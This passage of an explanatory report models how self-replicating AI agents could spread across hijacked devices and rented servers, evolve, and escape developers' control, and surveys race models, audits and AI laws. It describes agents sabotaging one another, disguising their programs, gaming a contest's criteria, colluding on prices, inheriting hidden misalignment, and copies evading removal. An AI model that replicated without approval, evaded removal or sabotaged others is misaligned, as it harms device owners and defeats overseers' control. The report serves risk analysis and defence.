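The formula assumes that copies spend most of their time looking for new machines. Anthropic's replicator would spend most of its time setting up, so its growth would probably stay near full speed until free machines were quite scarce, and then stop more abruptly than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that a cleaned machine can be reinfected, which is realistic for a television box whose owner restarts it without closing the security hole. Closing holes works better than cleaning because it permanently lowers K. If manufacturers secured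 half of the suitable devices before an outbreak, and attempts on those devices failed, g would fall by half and defenders would need to remove 11% of the copies a day instead of 21%.

Anthropic used the Kimwolf botnet, which infected more than two million devices at its peak, to estimate how large a successful replicator could get. If each copy of Gemma 4 needed fifteen devices, that many could run about 133,000 copies. Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take one agent 6,300 years, even at the fastest set-up time. But the copies would share the work. If their number doubled every three days and nobody removed any, one copy would become 133,000 in 51 days.

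The better objection is that the hijacked boxes could do little. Anthropic estimates that all two million together have the capacity of roughly 40 H100s. Anybody could rent that much for about $58,000 a month, at $2 an hour per chip, so the start-up with $100,000 a month would have more computing power than the whole fleet. A replicator would need some 500 million boxes of this kind to match the 10,000 H100s that METR's researchers argued about in 2024.

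Geo News reports that Anthropic also considered whether such models could gain access to more powerful processors. A replicator whose household devices together match the computing power of forty H100 data-centre chips would double that power by capturing five ordinary eight-chip servers. Far fewer companies own or rent out such servers than people own television boxes, and the companies are far better able to monitor their machines.

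## How copied and modified systems change over generations

The growth formulas treat all copies as alike, but some may set up new copies faster or stay hidden longer. Their descendants will then make up a growing share of the population, even if the total stays level. This natural selection can make a population better at spreading without anybody intending it. According to *Personality self-replicators*, evolutionary dynamics could quickly make an outbreak of self-copying agents worse. Whether this happens depends largely on what the copies can inherit.

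### What selection requires

Ali (2026), in *What does evolution need in order to work?*, takes three conditions for evolution from a book by Christoph Adami on biological information. New copies have to inherit features from old ones, those features have to vary, and the variations have to affect how many further copies each copy leaves. A feature that varies without affecting copying becomes more or less common only by chance.

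The four kinds of copying meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Kind of copying | What can vary | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised copying | Little, unless the operator runs several versions | The operator's choice |
| Instruction copying | Prompts, notes and tools | Success at getting accounts and avoiding cancellation |
| Weight copying | Prompts, notes and code, but not the weights | Success at getting machines and avoiding removal |
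| Successor training | Everything, including the weights | Whoever picks the successor, or its own success at spreading |

Identical copies of fixed weights do not evolve. Living things make mistakes when they copy their genes, but a computer can check a copied file against the original and replace any part that differs. The thousandth copy of a model is therefore exactly as good at breaking into servers as the first. If two different models were spreading, one might displace the other, but change would then stop because nothing would be producing new variants. Copying also preserves good behaviour, so if a model has been trained to accept being shut down, its copies keep the effects of that training.

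Retraining a model changes its weights but takes a lot of memory and compute. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues tested a less demanding method, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace for running code. It could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

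Each session in which a model edited its own weights took a few hours on one graphics chip, which an abandoned agent with a little money could afford to rent. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The gains in other sessions did not accumulate because every session began from the original weights. Selection could act on such edits only if later copies inherited them and added more.

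The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in the main series, which has no equivalent in mutation. The Adam Smith Institute's *Genes, Guesses and Going Concerns* points out that purposeful agents can rehearse, so a bad idea can fail in a trial before it does any harm. An agent that tests its changes could therefore improve with far fewer failed copies than blind evolution would need.

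### How fast a variant takes over

Suppose most copies double every ten days and a variant doubles every nine. After t days, the ratio of the variant to the others has grown by a factor of

2^(t/9) ÷ 2^(t/10) = 2^(t/90)

The ratio therefore doubles every 90 days. A variant that starts at 1% of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99, needs about 6.6 doublings, or about 600 days, to reach 1 to 1. A larger difference in growth rate would make this happen much faster.

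| How the variant differs from the others | Time from 1% to half of the population |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 9 days instead of 10 | 600 days |
| Doubles every 7 days instead of 10 | 155 days |
| Doubles every 5 days instead of 10 | 66 days |
| Doubles every 2 days instead of 10 | 17 days |
| Copies at the same speed but lasts 40 days before removal instead of 20 | 184 days |

However, growth would level off long before 600 days had passed. After that, a copy can spread only as removals free up machines, so copying quickly is less of an advantage. If copies last 20 days on average, the nine-day variant would need about 830 days instead of 600. The advantage of avoiding removal doesn't shrink in this way, so defenders who remove only the conspicuous copies would be selecting for inconspicuous ones, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave the most resistant bacteria.

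A new variant begins as a single copy, so its line can easily die out by chance. If each copy produces an average of 1.1 more before somebody removes it, the line will still die out about 91% of the time (1 ÷ 1.1), usually early on. Most small improvements would be lost before selection could spread them.

People can change the mix far more quickly. When the customs firm in the earlier example promotes its best-scoring version, that version goes from one copy to all of them overnight. People can also easily cancel a small advantage, provided that they can tell the variant apart from the others. Removing an extra 0.8% of the nine-day variant's copies each day (1 − 2^(−1/90)) would stop it from becoming more common.

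### What copies learn from earlier copies

The best evidence on inheritance is Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study, in which copies of the small model Qwen3.5-9B, all with the same weights, read notes left by earlier copies. Digital Trends reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Centrum.cz gives the later figure as a range of 61% to 84% and specifies that the test measured success at setting up the model on a device.

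This improvement comes from learning rather than selection, because it could happen even if every copy left exactly one descendant. Digital Trends compares it to the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the naturalist who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Lamarck was mostly wrong about animals, but software can easily work this way.

Notes this useful would also make selection much stronger. If set-up alone limited growth, raising its success rate from 45% to 84% would cut a ten-day doubling time to about 5.4 days. Copies with the notes would then grow from 1% to half of the population in about 11 weeks. At the set-up speeds Anthropic estimated for television boxes, five generations of Qwen3.5-9B would take six to eleven days.

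The gains may slow, though. Notes about installing a model on particular hardware help only until the copies have learned to do it, and a success rate of 84% leaves little room for improvement. Nobody has shown that notes could enable a small model to do tasks like planning a long break-in, which seem to depend more on the model itself.

Agents may also garble notes as they rewrite them. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that selection can preserve a useful version only if copying is accurate enough. In the simplest case, with a useful version that copies s times as fast as the others and passes intact to a share Q of its new copies, it lasts only if

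s × Q > 1

Notes that make copying 1.87 times as fast (84 ÷ 45) would last even if only 54% of new copies received them intact. An improvement that makes copying 11% faster, like the nine-day variant's, would last only if about 90% of new copies received it intact. Careless note-taking would therefore lose many small improvements but keep the large ones.

### Flaws that pass through training data

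Successors can inherit traits that nobody deliberately put into their training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned animals. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

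The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model. This gives some protection to a developer who trains on the outputs of an unrelated model, but developers who mostly fine-tune the same few open-weight models and reuse one another's data remain exposed. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

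Chan and colleagues worry that misaligned systems could deliberately "poison" the development of their successors. Clark fears that flaws could also build up without intent.

The share of systems with an inherited flaw depends on how often developers catch it. Suppose retraining introduces a flaw into 1% of clean systems in each generation, and testing removes it from 5% of the systems that have it. In the long run, a sixth of all systems would have the flaw (0.01 ÷ 0.06). If testing removed it from half of them, the share would be about 2%. These figures assume that the flaw doesn't affect how widely a system spreads. A flaw that helped a system score well or avoid deletion would become more common than this.

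### When agents get in one another's way

Copies that compete for the same machines may also interfere with one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how agents behave when their instructions conflict. Researchers told three agents running on the same Claude model to translate one program, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

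Agents running on every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging them without being asked to. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own programs as harmless or as belonging to another agent. Some of the malicious programs copied themselves.

The endings varied widely between models. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

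The Mythos 5 result is encouraging, but all three agents in each run used the same model. If agents came from unrelated developers, one that tends to seek a truce would often meet one that does not. If the first stops and the other carries on, the other keeps the machine, and over many encounters selection would favour agents that carry on. A truce that relies on a human to settle the dispute would also fail among abandoned copies, because no human is in charge of them.

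The same study found that agents running on the same model tend to act alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. In another, agents flooded a shared queue with 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. This uniformity leaves less variation for selection to act on, but it also means a large population can make the same mistake at once. Agents do diverge when their histories differ. Forty-five agents that started with the same prompt to look for software flaws built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

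Agents may also cooperate when nobody wants them to. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents worked together toward a goal nobody had set. If agents in a replicating population shared what they learned as readily, a useful change could reach copies not descended from the one that made it, and spread much faster than in the nine-day example.

### Whether people would breed obedient systems

Developers and customers already decide which AI systems multiply, and they mostly want systems that are useful and obedient. A theoretical biologist who writes as alexwasburne points out that tools have always replicated through people, from obsidian blades to mobile phones. On this view, AI systems are more like dogs than wild animals. The ancestors of dogs became tame because people kept the ones they liked.

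Selective breeding can greatly change how animals behave. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev bred silver foxes, choosing only the tamest of each generation as parents. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups sought out human contact as eagerly as dogs do, and by the twentieth, 35% did. AI developers have more control than Belyaev because they can test thousands of versions in a day, delete all but one, and correct its faults through training.

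People who supervise these systems can select against behaviour they don't want. A business that finds its bookkeeping agent making unauthorised copies will stop using it, and the supplier will lose money. But people can select only for what they notice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Users had helped to cause the flattery by approving of those answers.

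The systems may also influence the test. The Adam Smith Institute's essay observes that a failing company can lobby the government, while a mutation has no such influence over its environment. Similarly, in several of Anthropic's runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle their conflict with a performance contest, and the agent working in the programming language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others gave up the tasks their users had set. Customers may also have less choice than they think. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny, even without a direct way to communicate.

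The comparison with breeding is much weaker for copies that nobody funds or supervises. Some abandoned agents would still need customers, so they would have to remain useful. But a customer who buys a translation checks the translation, not whether the agent would obey an order to shut down, so selection would preserve usefulness without maintaining obedience. Agents running on hijacked machines would not even have to be useful.

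AI systems that copy themselves would not necessarily become more intelligent over generations. Alexwasburne cites the ecologist David Tilman's rule that when species compete for one limiting resource, the species that can keep reproducing on the least of it wins. For replicating AI, the resource might be memory on poorly guarded machines, and the winner might be a small model that does little except spread. The biologist Thomas Ray saw something like this in the early 1990s in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs. He started with a program of 80 instructions, and random changes soon produced a 45-instruction parasite that had lost its own copying routine and used its neighbours' instead.

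Selection could even work against self-improvement. Suppose some agents spend half of their computing time on research and therefore double in number every 20 days, while the others double every ten. If the agents doing research begin as half of the population, they will fall to 1% in about 133 days unless the research speeds up their copying before then. The research would have to more than double their copying speed for them to outgrow the others, and if the others could read the results, they would get the same benefit without doing the work. A population left to itself is therefore more likely to get better at hiding and spreading than at AI research. Someone who wanted it to get better at both could fund the research or release better successors into the population.

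## Why one developer's caution does not protect the rest

One developer is enough to start a population of replicating systems, so the number of developers matters as well as how careful each of them is. Suppose each of n developers independently has a chance q of releasing an uncontrolled replicating system in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one release is

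1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Nobody has measured q, each developer's yearly risk of a failure, but suppose for illustration that it is 0.1%. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 1% with ten developers and about 63% with a thousand. Making one of the thousand perfectly safe would lower that chance only from 63.23% to 63.19%, while halving every developer's risk would lower it to 39%. Extra years have the same effect as extra developers, so a hundred developers running this risk for ten years also give a 63% chance.

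A few developers can also create a high total risk if each accepts a large one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival, and compares several powers doing this to "global Russian roulette". If three powers each accepted an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 27%.

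### Testing the assumptions

Developers share models and tools, so their failures would not be independent. Suppose all the risk came from one popular program for running agents, which has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If it does, each developer has a 10% chance of a release. Each developer's overall risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one release among a thousand developers falls from 63% to 1%. The average stays at one release a year. But if the program has the flaw, about a hundred developers have a release together, which would be far harder to contain. If half of the risk were shared and half were independent, the chance of at least one release would be about 40%.

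It is hard to tell how much AI systems' failures overlap. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that separately trained models often give strikingly similar answers, but also that two models may agree just because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, based on whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The reason models agree matters less for the risk of releasing them, because a situation too hard for every model will cause failures at many developers at once.

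Developers also differ widely in how careful they are. Suppose 990 of the thousand each have a risk of 0.01% and the other ten each have a risk of 9%. The average is still about 0.1%, and the chance of at least one release is 65%, almost the same as before. If the 990 careful developers eliminated their risk entirely, that chance would fall only to 61%. If the ten careless developers instead reduced their risk to 0.01%, it would fall to under 10%.

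The formula counts every release equally, although a system on a frontier developer's machines could do much more than one on a start-up's. If a frontier developer has 100,000 chips, each of a thousand start-ups has 35, and each developer has a 0.1% annual risk of a release, the expected number of chips under an uncontrolled system each year is 100 for the frontier developer and 35 for all the start-ups together. The start-ups account for nearly all the chance of a release, but only about a quarter of the expected computing power involved. This comparison applies only while a system stays on its developer's machines. Once it has left, the compute it can get elsewhere matters instead.

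Most releases might also die out. If one in a hundred grew into a lasting population, a thousand developers would together have about a 1% chance of producing one each year, or 10% over a decade.

### Rivals who trade safety for speed

So far q has been fixed, but competition can change how careful developers choose to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI:

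1. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A successful winner gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

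Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then

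1 − μ/(en)

With μ and e both equal to 1, a single team takes every precaution. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

Adding teams can make this race safer when each team knows only its own capability, though Armstrong and colleagues found this only where capability matters much more than risk-taking. The teams that take risks are the weak ones, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

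A customs firm's AI agent can escape no matter who wins the race to build the first powerful AI, and the firm is not competing in that race. Assuming that the race has one winner and that only the winner's precautions matter is therefore a poor simplification for such a firm, though a fair one for a few frontier companies.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every player ends up with a working system and that the least restrained system determines whether there is a catastrophe. A player who is more careful than the least careful rival then becomes less competitive without making anyone safer. All players therefore loosen their restrictions to the same level, and which levels are possible depends only on the most reckless player's preferences.

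Yet in this model, adding players beyond two makes everyone more careful, because slightly looser restrictions are less likely to decide who wins. That likelihood is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.09 for ten and 0.001 for a thousand. According to Polborn's formula, this holds if players value winning less than they fear the catastrophe, but if they value winning ten times as much as they fear the catastrophe, the temptation to loosen restrictions peaks at four players. The comparison also assumes the most reckless player stays the same, whereas in practice each newcomer could be more reckless than anyone already there.

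Polborn later reached the opposite result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, written with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that a catastrophe shared by everyone cancels out of each racer's decision.

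There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development depended on the level of risk, their attitude to risk or their position in the race. According to its title, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. In a field of thousands of developers, nearly all are behind, though those with no hope of catching up may not be racing at all.

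### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers who want only what is best for everyone can still release too many systems. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of N people, each of whom can take some action alone and will do so only if it seems good for the world. Each person's estimate of the action's value contains a random error. A harmful action still happens if even one person's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. If each person independently has a chance p of making that mistake, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

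Suppose several research groups have each discovered how to make a small model replicate across household devices, and each will publish if it judges that publication would do more good than harm. Publication would help defenders but do net harm, equal in size to one standard deviation of the errors in the groups' estimates of its effect. If those errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each group has a 16% chance of judging publication beneficial. The chance that at least one group publishes is about half with four groups and 82% with ten.

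Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but did not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse is much weaker when the harm is obvious. If the harm is three times the standard deviation of developers' errors in estimating it, there is still a 74% chance that at least one of a thousand developers goes ahead. At four times, the chance is only 3%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve, and a few developers' judgement may be much worse than that assumption predicts.

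Developers who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by requiring stronger evidence of benefit when more people could take the same action. In one model of it, actions are as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors are as large as the typical differences between actions. Someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate. With two people, each should act only on an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least 1. But one developer who doesn't know this rule can undo the restraint of all the others.

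*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many people in history, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, did good by acting alone. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that it is unclear whether following their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. This is a strong objection to a general rule of deference, and it probably holds for most decisions about publishing AI research. It is weaker for releasing a replicating system, because nobody can recall the copies if an optimistic developer is wrong.

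### Costs that fall on others

A developer can judge the danger correctly and still take too much risk if other people would bear most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from systems that replicate fits this description, because copies can turn up months later on strangers' machines.

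Suppose the customs firm saves $20,000 a year by letting its agent start copies without anyone's approval. This creates a 0.1% annual chance of a release that would cost $100 million to clean up, an average cost of $100,000 a year. The firm should keep the approval step because that cost exceeds the savings. But if the firm is worth only $2 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is at most $2,000 a year. It therefore gains at least $18,000 a year by dropping the step, while others bear an average cost of at least $98,000 a year.

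*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that share the danger of catastrophe while racing for a commercial prize. Each of N companies counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

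The 75% chance for three companies is an assumption that Gan took from another group's scenario, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute figures. The chance is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. Competition for the prize also matters more than each company's failure to count all the danger it adds. If speed no longer helped a company win the prize, the chance for three companies would fall to 12%. If each company counted all the danger it added but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33%.

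### What changes as the number of developers grows

| | How careful each developer is | Overall danger |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | No change | Rises towards certainty of at least one release |
| Race in Armstrong and colleagues | Usually less careful | Usually rises |
| Contest in Polborn | More careful beyond two players, if the prize is small enough | Falls beyond two players |
| Unilateralist's curse | No change, unless developers demand stronger evidence | Rises towards certainty that somebody acts |
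| Costs that fall on others | Less careful, until each counts almost none of the harm | Rises |

The race models differ most when there are few competitors. A merger that left two frontier companies instead of three would reduce the danger in Gan's model but could increase it in Polborn's. For thousands of small developers, only Polborn's model predicts less danger, and only if they all compete for the same prize. Most small developers do not, so the way accident risk adds up across developers and the problem of harm falling on others describe their situation better than any race model does.

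### Why a developer might want its agents to replicate

Some developers will permit replication on purpose, so q includes the chance of deliberate replication as well as accidents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that earn money, pay for their own computing and use the surplus to set up copies. In one arrangement, each copy keeps a wallet for its own costs and sends part of its profit to the developer. At the prices given earlier, a copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about $1.19 a day to run. If each copy earned $2 a day and sent half its profit to the developer, a thousand copies would bring in about $400 a day with no further work from the developer.

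Agents may not be able to earn that much. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. But models have improved greatly since then, and an agent needs to succeed at only one kind of paid work.

Replication also protects a business from being cut off by a supplier. If a hosting company has a 20% chance of closing an agent's account in a given year, five copies at unrelated companies have about a 0.03% chance of all losing their accounts that year. A developer who worries about suspended accounts therefore has an ordinary reason to let an agent find new hosts for itself, but the same ability makes the agent hard to stop.

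Conway Research's *Automaton*, a free program for running agents, already lets them replicate. Its documentation describes an agent that needs "No human operator". A successful agent rents a new machine, funds its copy's wallet and writes the copy's first instructions. Every copy inherits three rules, the first of which is never to harm anyone, but the licence lets anyone change the code. The agents run on Conway's own cloud service, where they can pay without a human setting up an account, so Conway stands to gain customers when agents multiply.

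Other people build such systems out of curiosity. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy their own server hosting after a person launches the first one. The test used replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market.

A developer's motive affects how easy the copies are to stop. A developer who wants income will probably keep a shared wallet or some other connection to the copies, and can use it to cut off their money. Someone running an experiment, or acting on principle, may give every copy its own wallet and then abandon them. Qu and colleagues expect the profitable arrangements to appear first.

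### What restrains developers

Competition may not reward haste as much as the race models assume. When many developers can download nearly the same model, a slight lead is worth little, because customers can use a cheaper system that is good enough. In Gan's model, halving how much the prize depends on arriving early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If all companies published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan cautions that real companies publish late and keep some work private. A smaller prize also would not restrain developers who are careless out of ignorance or who want to cause harm.

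One company's restraint can sometimes spread to its rivals. Dziuda and colleagues find that if a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms both pause without government involvement, provided their systems are not already too far beyond what is safe. This is harder with more companies. In Gan's model, when N companies start out level, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps without winning. Any prize is enough when there are two companies, but with ten, the prize must be worth more than 80 times what each keeps, or the rivals speed up.

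Reputation gives established companies a strong reason to prevent failures that customers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to spend considerably on preventing many kinds of accident, but that frontier companies neglect research on rare catastrophes. A supplier will lose business if its bookkeeping agent deletes a client's records, but the client may not notice if the agent installs a copy of itself on a stranger's server, because the bookkeeping may still be excellent.

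Liability and insurance could influence a careless firm that is identifiable, has assets and has customers who require it to be insured. An insurer might ask about the missing approval step before anything went wrong. But liability and insurance would have little effect on an anonymous developer. Qu and colleagues add that an agent can keep running after its owner has lost interest in it or control of it, and that people acting from ideology or malice may not fear a lawsuit.

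Defenders, by contrast, can act without knowing who released a system or why, and the more developers are watching, the sooner one of them is likely to notice a new replicator. Removing it is harder because that depends on the owners of the infected machines. The owner of a hijacked television box suffers almost none of the harm it does to others, so they have as little reason to clean it as the customs firm had to keep its approval step.

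## Whether review, law and control of computing power can cover many developers

Careless developers and the owners of hijacked devices bear little of the harm they cause, so they need someone else to give them a reason to be careful. Auditors, lawmakers and the companies that make and rent out chips could each do this. But most of the available methods were designed for a few very large companies, and several fail long before there are a thousand developers.

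### More code than people can read

AI already writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies keep most of that code private, so Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

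The amount of code nearly tripled while the comment rate fell to between a third and a half of its old level, so the total number of comments stayed roughly the same. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but have too much to read. Some of the decline could also be harmless, if AI tools now catch trivial mistakes before a person looks. The decline is harder to explain as harmless for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. Other people reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

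Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Auditors with access to a company's internal systems choose a finished piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and prepare questions in private.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For up to about ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may not use AI to produce their answers. They do not have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that.
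4. The team passes if, for every important aspect of the work, at least one member understands it.
5. If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until somebody does understand it. Repeated failures cost the team its authority to release anything.

Auditors can check whether a company's staff understand their work by examining a small random sample of it. If staff fail to understand a quarter of the work, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, auditors need 90 pieces for the same chance. No company has tried this method yet, and it measures understanding rather than safety, so a team that understood a dangerous system would pass.

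### What a five-person firm could afford

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. At $150 an hour, the auditors would cost $150,000, half of what the start-up with $100,000 a month spends in that time. A single audit each quarter would cost about $7,000, which a five-person firm with that budget could afford. But four audits a year would have only a 34% chance of exposing a firm that misunderstands a tenth of its own work.

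There would also be too few auditors. Auditing each of a thousand firms once a quarter would take about 90 full-time experts, and running a programme like the pilot at every firm would take 2,000. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations can do this work even for the leading companies. They do not propose audits as a solution to self-improvement that spreads through open weights, because they expect serious self-improvement to require frontier models and a great deal of compute and data. The earlier growth calculations support this expectation for a single start-up, but replication can be done with a less capable model and much less compute and data.

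An older set of recommendations has a similar limit. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a workshop of 20 experts to propose four safeguards for frontier developers. Two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research, which the paper defines as the point where giving up the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. The other two should be in place by the time agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run.

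A five-person firm that builds on an open-weight model could adopt some of these safeguards easily and others not at all.

| Safeguard | What a five-person firm could do |
|---|---|
| Understand how the system's training and testing work | Understand its own changes, but not the original training |
| Detect agents that misuse compute | Cap spending and look at the bill every day |
| Tell the government quickly about new catastrophic risks | Make a phone call, if it recognised the risk and knew whom to call |
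| Prevent well-funded attackers and AI agents from stealing the software | Very little, and anyone can download the original weights anyway |

Small firms have less to review. When Karpathy left autoresearch running for 48 hours, the agent had time for nearly 600 experiments but kept only about 20 changes. A person can read 20 small changes in an afternoon. A five-person firm could therefore require one employee to explain every change to another, without help from AI, before a new version takes over. This works less well when the agent fine-tunes a model, because the change then consists of millions or billions of altered numbers, which people cannot read. They can read a sample of the training data and test the new model, including whether it still shuts down on command.

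However, nobody outside the firm would know whether it followed the rule. The customs firm also had a reviewer until it automated the handover.

### Which developers the laws reach

Whether the main AI laws in Europe and the United States cover a developer depends largely on how many operations it used to train a model. The three American laws in the table place their heaviest duties on developers that exceed the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

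| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Providers of any model above the threshold | Developers above both thresholds | Developers above both thresholds | Developers above both thresholds |
| Internal use | Unsettled | Included for large developers | Included for large developers | Included for large developers |
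| Replication | A recital lists it as a possible risk | Only as part of evading control | Only as part of evading control | Only as part of evading control |
| Reports of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Start date | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

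California's law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises, became the model for the other two states. All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois goes furthest because it also requires annual independent audits.

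*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that California and New York have nearly identical rules on developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must assess the risks of this use and send regulators confidential summaries every three months. The EU's AI Act applies to supplying a system "for own use". That might include a company's own research agents, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes the question as open.

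Almost every developer in the distributed scenario is below all of these thresholds. If the start-up with $100,000 a month spent everything on training, it would perform about 7 × 10²² operations a month and reach the European threshold after about 12 years and the American one after 116. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold. Even DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, is just under the European threshold. GPT-5 would be below the threshold in all three states, by Epoch's speculative estimate.

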